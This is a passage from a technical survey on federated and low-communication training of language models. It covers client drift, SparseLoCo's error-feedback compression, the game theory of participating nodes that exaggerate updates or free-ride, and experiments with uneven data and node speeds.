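which exceeds 1 whenever K is greater than 1. With ten steps of size 0.1 it is 1.47, so a deviation of 0.001 passes 2 within 20 rounds. The average of the two losses is zero for every x, so F remains constant while the parameter runs away. With a single local step per round, the two gradients would cancel exactly and the model would not move. The example depends on a loss that falls without limit. Common training losses cannot fall below zero, so growth of this kind would have to slow down or stop at some point, but the proof shows that convergence isn't guaranteed when some of the nodes' losses curve downwards.

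The toy model follows one number, while a network has billions of parameters that affect one another. The toy model also keeps r and b constant, but both change during a run. When client drift is the source of the error, r and b depend on each other. In the two-node example, reducing η from 0.01 to 0.001 makes b about ninety times smaller and the correction, 1 − r, about nine times smaller, so the final deviation falls by a factor of about ten. A direction that is flat early in training may also become curved later, and the loss would then start to correct errors in that direction.

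Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, partly corrects the error even where the loss is flat. At the peak step size that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B, it would remove about 0.036 percent of a parameter's value in a round of 30 steps. With b = 0.01, the parameter would then level off near 28 instead of growing without limit. But weight decay pulls the parameter towards zero, which may not be the value it would have had without the error.

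### Compression with error feedback

Nodes that compress their updates deliberately introduce an error in every round. In the Covenant-72B run, a node sends only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update. The usual selection rule is Top-k, which keeps the k values furthest from zero. If the node discarded the rest, the errors could accumulate and slow convergence, as *SCAPE* (2026) explains. Error feedback prevents this by storing what the node did not send and adding it to later updates.

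The run used SparseLoCo, a method that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced. Lidin and colleagues write its rule for each node as

sent = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ)),

new e = βe + Δ − sent.

Δ is the node's update for this round (its pseudo-gradient), and e is the buffer of values left over from earlier rounds. The node multiplies the buffer by β (0.95 in this run) before adding the new update. Top-k then picks the largest values, and Q rounds each to one of four levels so that it fits into two bits. Whatever the node did not send stays in the buffer, including the rounding error from Q.

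As a simplified example of the decay's effect, suppose a node sends its buffered value only once it reaches 1, and then sends all of it. With a decay factor of 0.95, a steady signal of 0.2 per round builds up to 0.2, 0.39, 0.57 and so on, reaching 0.90 after five rounds and 1.06 in the sixth, when the node sends it. The signals from those six rounds add up to 1.2, so the decay has removed about 12 percent. A steady signal of 0.04 levels off at 0.04 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.8, where the buffer loses as much each round as it gains, so the node never sends it. The same is true of any steady signal below 0.05.

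With β = 1, the buffer would lose nothing, so what the node has sent plus what remains in its buffer would always equal everything it computed. The node would send the weaker signal in the 25th round. Lidin and colleagues say the buffer allows heavy compression "without information loss", which is strictly true only for β = 1. With β = 0.95, an unsent value loses half its size in about 14 rounds.

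However, Sarfi and colleagues found that the decaying buffer works much like momentum, in which older updates also fade, and they use it to replace the momentum that DiLoCo applies to the combined update. In their tests, SparseLoCo could reach a lower final loss than uncompressed DiLoCo. Decay also reduces the influence of outdated values. A leftover value reflects the model as it was many rounds ago, so it may point in the wrong direction by the time the node sends it. Choosing β therefore means balancing the loss of useful signals against the use of outdated ones.

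Top-k selection has no fixed threshold of 1. SparseLoCo divides each parameter matrix into 64 × 64 blocks and selects the 64 largest values in each block, so whether a value is selected depends on the other values in its block. If 64 others each have a steady signal of 1, they are selected every round, and the value with a signal of 0.04 stays at 0.8, as in the simplified version. If one of them drops below 0.8, the weaker value is selected. If all 4,096 signals were equally strong, each value could be selected once every 64 rounds, but only about 30 percent of each signal would survive the decay. Selecting within blocks also prevents large updates in one part of the network from excluding small updates in another, which could happen if the largest values were selected across the whole model.

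Compression can bias the model if it always drops the same parameter's signal. That parameter then does not move, even though moving it would lower F. The exclusion may not last, because the signal may grow as the rest of the model changes, or another node may send it if the competing signals in the same block are weaker there.

Even without decay, error feedback does not always make the model converge to the optimum. *A Tight Theory of Error Feedback Algorithms in Distributed Optimization* (Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives an example with two nodes whose individual optima are 1 and −1 and whose shared optimum is 0. With a step size of 0.1 and a compressor that can be wrong by up to half of each value, the model can alternate forever between +0.026 and −0.026. These errors cancel on average, and smaller steps make the swings smaller. The cycle requires compression errors chosen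 to produce it, and the proof does not show that Top-k would make such errors.

A variant called EF21 avoids such cycles. Each node keeps a running estimate of its own gradient and sends a compressed version of the difference between its current gradient and that estimate. The server uses the average of the nodes' estimates. As the model settles, the differences shrink towards zero, and so do the compression errors. Thomsen and colleagues prove that EF21 converges even when the nodes have different optima, provided their losses are smooth and strongly convex. Under the same conditions, classic error feedback converges if the nodes share an optimum. The nodes in SparseLoCo come close to sharing one, since they train on slices of the same body of text. But they also use decay, many local steps and the Adam optimiser, which these proofs do not cover.

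The buffer is as large as the model and, according to *SCAPE*, usually takes four bytes per value, or 288 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues reduced this burden by moving the buffer off the graphics processors while the nodes trained. Each buffer exists only on the node that filled it, so when a node leaves the network for good, its unsent values are lost. The formula also subtracts from the buffer everything a node submits, so if the validator leaves a submission out of a round, its values are in neither the shared model nor the buffer.

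## Game theory of nodes with interests of their own

The proofs about unequal work and small errors assume that every node sends the update the algorithm specifies. A hospital, company or paid operator running a node may gain by sending something else. Game theory studies such choices by assigning each participant a payoff and working out its best action, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no participant can gain by changing only its own action.

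### Exaggerating an update

A node can distort the shared model without wishing the others any harm. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show that a node that cares only about its own accuracy can gain by exaggerating its updates. Their example has four nodes and a model with one parameter, x. The losses are

F₁ = x²

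F₂ = (x − 1)² + 1

F₃ = 3(x − 2)² + 2

F₄ = (x − 0.5)² + 3.

With equal weights, F = 1.5x² − 3.75x + 4.8125, which has its minimum at x = 1.25. The nodes compute exact gradients and send messages after every step, so there is no client drift. Node 1's true gradient is 2x, but it sends 6x, as if its loss were 3x². The four messages then sum to zero at x = 0.9375, where the model settles.

| Node | Its own optimum | Loss at 1.25 (all honest) | Loss at 0.9375 (node 1 triples) |
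|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average (F) | 1.25 | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Node 1 cuts its loss by 44 percent. Nodes 2 and 4 also lower theirs, because their optima lie on the same side, but node 3's loss rises by more than the other three losses fall combined.

By tripling its gradient, node 1 has changed the weights from a quarter each to one half for itself and one sixth for each of the others. The reweighted objective is the same kind of surrogate that Wang and colleagues derived for unequal step counts, except that here a node has chosen it. Under FedAvg with small steps, node 1 could get the same weight by taking three times as many local steps, which would look like diligent training. FedNova corrects for extra steps, but if the server relies on the nodes to report their step counts, a node that takes 30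 steps and reports 10 still triples its weight relative to the others.

Node 1 benefits from raising its multiplier above three. With a multiplier of c, the model settles at 7.5/(c + 5), so a multiplier of 10 brings it to 0.5 and a multiplier of 100 to 0.07. The model can't overshoot node 1's optimum, because node 1's gradient is zero there. But the step size limits how large the multiplier can be. With a step size of 0.1, training diverges once the multiplier passes 35, which would also hurt node 1.

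If Node 3 responds by also tripling its gradient, the model settles at 1.39. Node 1 is then worse off than if everyone had been honest. The average loss is 2.50, only slightly above the honest 2.47, because the two exaggerations nearly cancel here. But each node would still gain from a larger multiplier whatever the other did, so there is no equilibrium until the multipliers are large enough to make training unstable.

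### When every node may exaggerate

Chakarov and colleagues do find an equilibrium in a simpler game with a single round. Each node wants to learn a number of its own, which is the sum of a value common to all the nodes and a difference particular to that node. It measures its number with some noise, multiplies the measurement by whatever it likes and sends the result. The server returns the plain average to everyone. Let P be the variance of the common value, s the variance of the nodes' differences and v the variance of the measurement noise. If N nodes have equally good data, the formula for the equilibrium multiplier reduces to

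c = N(s + P) / (v + s + NP).

With 100 nodes, P = 1, s = 1 and v = 0.1, each node multiplies its measurement by 1.98, which raises every node's expected squared error from 0.99 to 1.96. They would all be better off if they were all honest, but then any one node could gain by exaggerating. If the nodes are more alike, with s = 0.1, the multiplier is only 1.10 and the error rises from 0.100 to 0.110. Nodes with very noisy measurements send less than they measured, because they gain more from averaging than from pulling the average towards themselves.

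The multiplier stays finite in this game because a message is a fixed number, which doesn't shrink as a gradient does when the model approaches the node's optimum. A large multiplier can therefore push the average past the value the node wanted.

Chakarov and colleagues conclude that exaggeration raises the error if the nodes differ enough. Their printed formula for the honest error divides one term by N, but their derivation gives N². With that corrected, exaggeration in a large network raises the error whenever the nodes differ at all. The extra error approaches s²/P, so it quadruples when the variance between nodes doubles.

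### Charging for large updates

To discourage exaggeration, Chakarov and colleagues propose a payment after every step. The server charges node i

C × (‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other nodes),

where mᵢ is the update that node i sent, ‖mᵢ‖ is its length and C sets the size of the payments. A node with a negative charge receives money. The charges always add up to zero, so the server makes no profit.

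In the four-node example at x = 1.25, the honest messages are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. Node 1 receives 1.33C if it is honest. If it triples its message to 7.5, it pays 48.67C instead, which leaves it 50C worse off in that step alone. But node 3 pays 17.33C even though it is honest, because its gradient is the largest in magnitude.

The payments make nodes "approximately truthful". Suppose a node's true gradient is g and it sends a·g plus random noise of size b. The node is approximately truthful if b and the typical (root-mean-square) length of the change, (a − 1)g, are both at most a small number ε (epsilon). For node 1 at x = 1.25, where g = 2.5, an ε of 0.1 allows a multiplier a of up to 1.04.

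Chakarov and colleagues prove that, for a suitable C, a node's best strategy is approximately truthful if all the others are honest, and that the node loses little by being completely honest instead. A stricter standard requires larger payments, since halving ε doubles C. If the differences between nodes are bounded, the most that any one node can pay in total shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

The proof assumes that the losses are smooth and strongly convex and that nodes exchange gradients after every step. It therefore doesn't cover neural networks or methods such as FedAvg and DiLoCo, in which nodes take many local steps between exchanges. It also assumes that nodes value money and accuracy on a common scale.

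Another assumption is that nodes may enlarge their gradients or add noise but never shrink or reverse them. This matters because a shorter update incurs a smaller charge. Node 3 could halve its message from −4.5 to −2.25 and save 15.19C in that step. A charge high enough to stop node 1 from exaggerating might lead node 3 to understate its gradient, and the model would again drift towards 0.

Chakarov and colleagues trained neural networks on three datasets: handwritten characters from 3,597 clients, Twitter messages from 2,153 clients and lines of Shakespeare's plays from 800 clients. They merged each dataset's clients into three large nodes, one of which multiplied its gradients while the other two reported theirs honestly. Training took 10,650 steps on the handwriting data and 3,550 on each of the other two datasets. Each result is an average over ten runs.

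On the handwriting and Shakespeare data, when C was large enough, the more a node exaggerated, the worse off it was. On the Twitter data, exaggerating brought only a marginal benefit even without a charge. The charge also worked with FedAvg, which the proof doesn't cover, and when the server took the median of the updates instead of the mean.

With only three nodes, each has a lot of influence. If all the losses have the same curvature, tripling a gradient raises a node's weight from 33 to 60 percent among three nodes, but from 0.1 to 0.3 percent among a thousand. The experiments also include no case in which all three nodes exaggerate at once, though the theory predicts that every node would then be worse off.

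### Competitors who gain from each other's errors

Two insurers might train a fraud detector together while each hopes to end up with the better one. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, model this by giving each node the payoff

average squared error of the other nodes − λ × its own squared error.

The factor λ (lambda) measures how heavily a node weights its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. In the basic game, the nodes estimate a common average in a single round. Each node is supposed to send the average of its own data, but it can add noise. It can then subtract its own noise from the result, so only its rivals get a less accurate estimate.

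The rivals can protect themselves by relying more on their own data. But even a noisy average contains some information, so they gain by giving it some weight, and extra noise then harms them. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium with a finite amount of manipulation, so learning together has no value.

This result assumes that nodes can add unlimited noise, but a server could reject absurd updates. In a variant, Dorner and colleagues cap the noise each node can add. If the cap equals V, the variance of an honest message, every node adds as much noise as it can, and its expected error with N nodes is 2V/(N + 1). With ten nodes, this is 0.18V, compared with 0.10V if all are honest and V if each works alone. Nodes that cheat this much still get most of the benefit of working together. The capped case is probably closer to practice than the unlimited one.

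A penalty can restore honesty even without a cap. The server charges each node C times the squared distance between its update and the average update, and divides the money among the other nodes. Suppose one of ten nodes adds noise with a variance of 100. This adds noise with a variance of 1 to the average, so the cheat gains by raising the error of each rival that relies on it by 1. The cheat's net charge rises by 80C, which exceeds the gain if C is above 0.0125. If the others are honest, joining is also better than working alone when λ is above 0.12, so only a node that cares at least roughly eight times as much about its rivals' errors as about its own would have reason not to join.

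For participants who can't or won't pay each other, Dorner and colleagues propose that the server return a noisier result to any node whose update looks suspicious. They later found an error in the theorem behind this proposal while trying to check the paper's results with a language model and Lean, a system for verifying proofs. A node that ignores the server's result isn't affected by noise in it, so it can send unlimited noise without harming itself. The corrected theorem applies only to nodes that give the shared result at least some weight.

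In tests with neural networks, a third of the clients added noise to their gradients. On handwritten characters, a noise level of 9 raised the final loss by 0.042, and a charge of C = 0.00005 was enough to make adding noise unprofitable. Even at four times that charge, when everyone was honest, 90 percent of clients paid less than 0.006 each over the whole run. The charge had to be higher on Twitter data, because a noise level of 5 raised the loss by 0.079. At the highest charge tested on that data, the corresponding limit for honest clients was 0.034.

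Honest nodes with unusual data pay more, because the penalty applies to them as well as to liars. Dorner and colleagues warn that such nodes may decide not to join, although the model may need their data most. The penalty would then itself cause drift towards the typical nodes. It may also fail if enough nodes collude to move the average, because each of them then pays less.

### Letting others collect the data

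A node may also send nothing and still take the finished model. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, study nodes that pay for every example they collect and want an accurate model at the lowest cost. In one version of their model, accuracy depends on the number of examples, m, as follows:

accuracy = best possible accuracy − 2√(k/m),

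where k measures the difficulty of the task.

Suppose the best possible accuracy is 0.95 and k = 1. Each example lowers node A's utility by 0.000001, in the same units as accuracy. If node A works alone, it stops at 10,000 examples, where the accuracy gained from one more would only offset that loss, and its model reaches an accuracy of 0.93. Each example lowers node B's utility by eight times as much, so node B stops at 2,500 examples and reaches 0.91.

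Now a server trains one model on everyone's data and gives it to both nodes. With A's 10,000 examples in the pool, one more example is worth 0.000001 to B but costs B 0.000008 to collect, so B collects none. B still gets a better model than before, but the two nodes together collect 10,000 examples instead of 12,500. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with any number of nodes, only the one with the lowest cost contributes. If the task is too expensive for any node alone, no node collects any data.

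They assume all examples are interchangeable, so free-riding makes the model less accurate but doesn't change its target. If the nodes had different kinds of data, a model trained only on data from the node whose examples cost least would also optimize that node's objective rather than F.

The proposed remedy ties the accuracy of the model a node receives to how much data it contributes. A node that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that amount, each further example adds accuracy worth slightly more than the example costs to collect, until the node receives the full model. With three or more nodes that all have A's costs, each would contribute at least 15,000 examples, or close to 30,000 in a very large network, and receive the full model. However, each node's payoff is the same as if it had worked alone, because collecting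 the extra data costs as much as the improvement in the model is worth.

The server must know what each node pays for its data, or give up some of the benefit to get the nodes to reveal it. It must also be able to withhold the good model, which is easy if the nodes send their data once and wait for the result. But in federated averaging, a node needs the current model to compute its next update, so a server that gave it a worse model would get worse updates back.

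### Leaving once the model is good enough

In *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning and How to Prevent Them*, Han, Patel and colleagues (2023) consider nodes that do honest work but stop early. Each round uses some of a node's resources, and the node gains nothing from lowering its own loss below a certain threshold. So its best choice is to leave for good as soon as the model reaches that threshold on its own data.

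In one example, two nodes each want to separate positive from negative points with a straight line. One line separates all the points correctly, but the line that best fits either node's data alone misclassifies 20 percent of the other's. If one node leaves and the model moves to the remaining node's preferred line, the average error across both nodes rises from zero to 10 percent. One line suited both nodes, so their only conflict was over who would keep working.

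Han and colleagues also trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images, with five local steps per round and very different data on each node. Average accuracy across the nodes peaked at about 46 percent before any node left, and was about 22 percent after 500 iterations and several departures. A node that has left has no weight in later rounds, as if all its uploads failed, so the model drifts towards the nodes that remain. Unlike with random dropouts, the remaining nodes are the ones the model performed worst for at the time.

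To keep nodes from leaving, Han and colleagues designed ADA-GD, an algorithm that adjusts the combined gradient when some nodes are close to their threshold, so that the model improves for the others without satisfying those nodes too soon. They prove that, for convex losses and under some further conditions, the model becomes good enough for every node and none leaves early. Nodes that could have been satisfied first have to wait for the rest. Paying nodes for every round gives them a different reason to stay, but it requires a rule for what to pay for.

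### Paying for one task among several

In economics, a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to do work that the principal can only partly observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built a model that can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs consist of several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If pay rewards only the measured task, a worker with limited time shifts effort to it from the others. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out.

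A node that earns money by reducing the loss is in a similar position. Suppose the organisers want the model to do well on two kinds of text, A and B, with losses ½x² and ½(x − 10)² and equal weights. The best compromise is x = 5, where the average loss F is 12.5. If the contribution score uses only text of kind A, nodes earn the most by moving x to 0. The measured loss is then zero, but F has doubled to 25. This can happen even when every node sends honest updates, because the network pays them to reduce the loss on A instead of F.

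The organisers can largely avoid this by scoring updates on random samples of all the text that F covers. If nodes can't predict the sample, they have to lower F itself to do well. That addresses the payment gap but not the goal gap, because the score still leaves out whatever F leaves out. For example, a node might be able to filter out false or dangerous text, but if that doesn't lower the measured loss, the node earns nothing for the time it spends.

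An organiser could remove this distortion by paying the same amount for every update that passes a minimum check. But a node would then earn as much for a poor update that passed as for a good one, which would make free-riding more attractive. Unlike an employer, the organiser of a permissionless network can't choose who takes part or watch them work, and can judge them only by the updates they submit.

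Performance pay also shifts risk to the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a tension in standard theory between rewarding work and protecting a cautious worker from risk. A contribution score based on a small random sample will vary by chance from round to round. A large operator with many machines can average this out, but the owner of a single machine may not be able to afford several bad rounds and may leave. The mix of participants could then change even if the score is fair on average.

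### Operators who run default software

All these models assume that nodes choose whatever benefits them most. Many operators install the software they are given and leave it running. Such a node sends honest updates even if it could gain by exaggerating, and it doesn't leave when its own loss is low enough. Han and colleagues call nodes that never leave "irrational", but ignoring a small gain may be sensible for someone with one machine.

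A node often gains little by exaggerating its gradient. Suppose its optimum is 0, the other nodes' optima average 10 and all losses have the same curvature. Tripling its gradient lowers the node's loss by 56 percent in a network of four, but by only 0.4 percent in a network of a thousand. To pull the model halfway to its own optimum there, the node would need a multiplier of 999, which a simple limit on the size of updates would catch. Strategic exaggeration is therefore a more plausible worry among a few hospitals or banks than among millions of phones.

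Drift can still occur when operators run default software. Phones that train only while charging shift the weights without any calculation by their owners. And if one developer finds a way to earn more from a contribution score and publishes the modified program, thousands of operators can adopt it without understanding the game. The theory may then predict which program spreads, even though it describes hardly any of the people running it. This is most likely where the payoff is money, because an operator can see at once which program earns more. A hospital would need careful tests to find out whether exaggeration had improved its model.

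People who act strategically don't always behave as the theory predicts. Dorner and colleagues cite an experiment in which human raters could settle on dishonest strategies even though the payment rule had an honest equilibrium. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows only that no node gains by being the first to cheat, so a group that is already cheating may keep doing so. Dorner and colleagues recommend using their own penalties only among firms, because individuals often have less competitive motive and large payments that depend on luck would be unfair to them.

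## Experiments with unequal data and unequal speed

The proofs about unequal work and client drift don't cover language models trained with Adam, so only experiments can show how much the proven gaps matter for them. Most experiments report validation loss, the loss on text the model did not train on, or perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that loss. A loss of 2.7 is a perplexity of about 15, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

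### Random and clustered data in DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* includes a direct test of unequal data. A team at Google DeepMind trained a model with 150 million parameters on web text for 24,000 ordinary steps, then divided the text among eight nodes. Each node took another 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500. One version divided the text at random. In the other, an algorithm sorted the text into eight clusters of similar documents, and each node received one cluster. The model improved faster early on with random data, but the final perplexity was 15.08 with random data and 15.02 with clustered data. With 4, 16 or 64 nodes, the two versions differed in perplexity by at most 0.11.

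At this size, giving each node a different kind of web text did not noticeably raise the average loss. However, every node took the same number of steps, and the server weighted each clustered update by the number of examples in the cluster. The effective weights therefore matched the intended ones, so the test could measure client drift but not the gap that unequal step counts cause.

With clustered data, increasing the local steps per round from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent, and randomly discarding half of all updates raised it by only 2.1 percent. Every node was equally likely to lose an update, so the losses did not consistently reduce any cluster's influence on the shared model.

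DiLoCo also did better than conventional training with the same data and computing time, which reached 15.30. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated this comparison with a model of the same size and eight nodes. In the original experiment, DiLoCo caught up with the conventional run after about 64,000 steps, but in the repeat it did so only at the end, after 88,000.

### Why nodes with different data can share an optimum

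Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* that standard theory overstates the harm from unequal data. Standard proofs bound the harm using a measure of how much the nodes' gradients disagree. But disagreements can cancel when the server averages the updates, so even a large disagreement may not move the shared model away from the optimum.

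They propose to measure the "average drift at optimum", ρ (rho), instead. Every node starts at x\*, the minimum of F, and takes H local steps of size η with exact gradients. If node i ends at xᵢ, then

ρ = ‖Σ pᵢ(x\* − xᵢ)‖ / (ηH).

If ρ is zero, a round of FedAvg leaves the model at the optimum, however far the individual nodes have moved. The earlier pair of nodes with equal curvature and optima of 0 and 10 have gradients of 5 and −5 at x = 5. These gradients differ greatly, but after equal numbers of steps the nodes' movements cancel, so ρ is zero. For the pair with curvatures 1 and 4, the average moved by 1.61 in ten steps of size 0.1. Since ηH is 1, ρ is also 1.61.

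Nodes with very different data can have a small ρ if the same rule connects inputs to answers everywhere. Suppose many nodes learn to predict the rent of a flat from its size. Some hold data on small flats and others on large ones, but rent is always 20 euros per square metre plus random variation. A node with few examples will estimate slightly more or less than 20, so its gradient at 20 is not zero. These errors are random and unrelated to the size of the flats, so they cancel out over many nodes.

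Wang, Das and colleagues prove this for linear models. With M nodes and n examples on each, the disagreement between gradients shrinks as 1/√n, while ρ shrinks as 1/√(nM). With 10,000 nodes, averaging reduces the drift by a further factor of 100. Local steps then only help. If the nodes with curvatures 1 and 4 had the same optimum, ten local steps of size 0.1 would close 82 percent of the remaining distance per round, compared with 25 percent for a single step.

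Predicting the next word may often be a task of this kind. A language model sees the preceding text, so it can usually tell a recipe from a contract, and different nodes' documents still mostly support the same continuation of a given sentence. This could explain why, in the DiLoCo experiment, the average of the clustered nodes' updates was just as useful as the average of the random nodes' updates, even though the clustered nodes' updates were much less alike. The nodes' data do conflict when the same words continue differently on different nodes. After "she put the shopping in the", a British writer may continue with "boot" and an American with "trunk". A model that is too small to learn every node's material also has to trade accuracy on some nodes' data for accuracy on others'.

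Wang, Das and colleagues measured the drift on handwritten characters and on next-word prediction for posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. At an approximate optimum, ρ² stayed close to zero as the number of local steps rose, while the limit that standard proofs rely on kept growing. In a FedAvg run on the handwriting data, the limit was about ten times the actual error after both 50 and 100 rounds. They accept that unequal data harm training when researchers divide a dataset artificially, as Karimireddy and colleagues did when they sorted characters by class, but they claim that data from real users often conflict much less.

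This is good evidence about client drift on two realistic tasks, but neither task involved a large language model, and the convergence proof assumes strongly convex losses. The definition of ρ also has every node take the same number of steps, so the argument doesn't contradict the 2020 proof.

### The cost of infrequent exchange when data are alike

Infrequent exchange worsens results even when all nodes hold similar data. Sarfi and colleagues measured this effect in their tests of SparseLoCo, where each node held a similar slice of one collection of web text. They trained models with 512 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens. Ordinary training, with an exchange after every step, reached a loss of 2.69. The SparseLoCo column gives the best result among several levels of compression.

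| Local steps per round | Nodes | DiLoCo (all values sent) | SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 2.76 | 2.70 |
| 15 | 32 | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 8 | 2.81 | 2.78 |
| 50 | 32 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 8 | 2.87 | 2.82 |
| 100 | 32 | 3.05 | 3.02 |

In the worst case, DiLoCo's loss was 0.36 higher than that of ordinary training, which makes its perplexity about 43 percent higher. The nodes' data were alike, so this gap reflects slower progress, not drift. The gap is also far larger than the difference between random and clustered data in DiLoCo, so a study of unequal data needs a control run with the same number of nodes and local steps.

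SparseLoCo does better than DiLoCo only with a suitable level of compression. With 32 nodes and 100 local steps, its best run sent 12.5 percent of the values. Sending only 0.78 percent raised the loss to 3.29, above DiLoCo's 3.05. Sarfi and colleagues also varied how quickly unsent values decay in each node's buffer. In a smaller model with 50 local steps and the heaviest compression, keeping almost all of the unsent values gave a loss of 3.21, compared with 3.08 at the usual decay of 0.95. Outdated values therefore seem to do more harm than discarding some weak signals.

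The gap in loss between distributed and ordinary training may shrink in larger models. With 16 nodes and 50 local steps, DiLoCo's loss was 0.18 above that of ordinary training at 512 million parameters, but only 0.03 above it at 2 billion. The larger model also trained on about four times as much text, so its size may not be the only reason for the smaller gap. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Central training did better than federated training at 75 million parameters, but the results were nearly identical at 1.3 billion.

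Some networks combine large computing clusters with groups of weaker machines. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which machines too small for the whole model each computed some of its layers and compressed the results they passed on. This compression gives the group's update a consistent bias. Eight copies of a 512-million-parameter model exchanged updates every 50 steps. The loss was 2.73 without this compression, 2.84 when all copies used it and 2.82 when half did. At the strongest compression setting, the loss was 3.07 when all copies used it and 3.00 when half did.

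Averaging with uncompressed copies should halve the bias, but it removed only about a fifth of the extra loss. When the copies exchanged gradients after every step, mixing compressed and uncompressed copies gave a slightly higher loss than compressing all of them (2.83 against 2.81). Obeidi and colleagues suggest that local steps let the bias build up, leaving more for the uncompressed copies to correct. The difference of 0.02 is weak support for this, but the gap of 0.07 at the strongest setting is more convincing.

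### Unequal speed

When nodes differ in speed, either the fast ones must wait or the server must accept updates at different times. In *GeoMesh*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on four types of chip, with network speeds set to imitate links between distant regions. Under DiLoCo, the fastest chip spent 20.9 percent of its time waiting for the others and 65.8 percent on communication.

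Asynchronous training avoids the wait because the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, but a slow node may have computed its update from an outdated version of the model. Shin and colleagues compared DiLoCo with the asynchronous method from *HALoS* (2025). After 3 billion tokens, perplexity was 23.0 with DiLoCo and 25.7 with HALoS. The researchers attribute the difference to outdated updates, but the methods also combine updates differently, and nodes took 50 local steps under DiLoCo and 32 under HALoS, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

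*Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (2024) suggests that engineers can recover most of this loss. In tests with models of up to 150 million parameters, a simple asynchronous method needed more updates than synchronous training. The researchers then changed how the server used momentum and adjusted each node's number of local steps to its speed. With these changes, asynchronous training matched synchronous training's performance per update.

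GeoMesh keeps training synchronous but gives faster chips more local steps and larger batches, so that all chips finish at about the same time. If four nodes share 200 local steps, a node that provides 40 percent of the total speed takes 80 of them. GeoMesh weights each node's update by the number of tokens the node processed. This does no harm if all nodes draw on the same text, but if each node had its own kind of text, the text on the fastest machines would count for more. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a related method, in which a node with a slow connection takes fewer local steps while the others take 30. In a test with eight nodes, this method was considerably faster than DiLoCo, but it could also reduce the weight of the slow node's data.

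In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) varied speed and data together. Five nodes trained a small language model on multilingual web text, taking from 0.74 to 7.50 seconds per step. The fastest node sent 58.2 percent of the updates, and the two slowest together sent 12 percent. If every node holds a different language and the organisers have promised them equal weight, the fastest should contribute 20 percent and the two slowest 40 percent together.

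One remedy tested was to give slower nodes fewer local steps per update, so that each node sends between 19 and 22 percent of the updates. This did not consistently lower the loss, and it probably doesn't give the nodes' data equal weight again either. A node ten times slower takes a tenth as many steps in total, so its updates arrive as often as the others' but are smaller. By the small-step formula, its data would still have about a tenth of the weight.

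Al Asif and colleagues' method compares each part of an incoming update with the server's momentum, which summarises recent updates. It keeps the parts that agree with the momentum, weakens those that point against it and turns the rest towards it. When all nodes had similar data, the method's final training loss was 7.35, compared with 7.89 for a standard asynchronous method. When the nodes had data in different languages, the losses were 7.91 and 8.29 respectively.

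The correction lowered the average loss in both cases, but it may favour the fastest node. That node's updates make up most of the momentum, so the method could wrongly correct updates that help the model learn another language. An experiment in *HALoS* gives some reason for concern about momentum. It assigned the lines of different Shakespeare characters to different nodes and trained a tiny model to predict the next letter. Adding momentum on the global server lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, which the paper attributes to averaging updates that point in conflicting directions.

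The HeLoCo losses are also very high, equivalent to perplexities between about 1,600 and 4,000. These models had learned little, so a well-trained model may behave differently.

### Average loss and loss per group

The average loss can stay almost the same even when the objective has changed, because the nodes' weighted gradients cancel at the minimum of F. A small move away from that minimum lowers some nodes' weighted losses by almost as much as it raises the others'.

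The two nodes in the earlier example have optima of 0 and 10 and equal curvature. At x = 5, both have a loss of 12.5. If the effective weights shift from 50:50 to 60:40, the model settles at 4. Node A's loss falls to 8 and node B's rises 44 percent to 18, but their average, F, rises only 4 percent, from 12.5 to 13.

The same could happen in a language model. The DiLoCo experiment gives one perplexity for the whole validation set. If its eight clusters were of equal size, perplexity could be 10 percent higher on one and just over 1 percent lower on each of the others without changing the average. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happened, but the reported figure would not show it.

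Detecting such a shift requires separate test data for each group. In *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (2026), for example, the server holds 501 test examples in each of eight languages. The experiments vary the mix of languages on each node but keep the amount of data the same.

*Pretrained Models for Multilingual Federated Learning* (2022) shows that average perplexity can hide large differences between languages. It reports perplexities for eight languages under several training set-ups, using Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Between two of these set-ups, the average improved from 6.7 to 5.7, entirely because Spanish fell from 13.9 to 6.1. Perplexity rose from 3.3 to 4.2 for Lithuanian and from 4.8 to 5.6 for Portuguese. Between another two set-ups, the average rose from 10.4 to 21.6, but Portuguese rose from 8.9 to 35.6 and Czech only from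 5.4 to 7.1.

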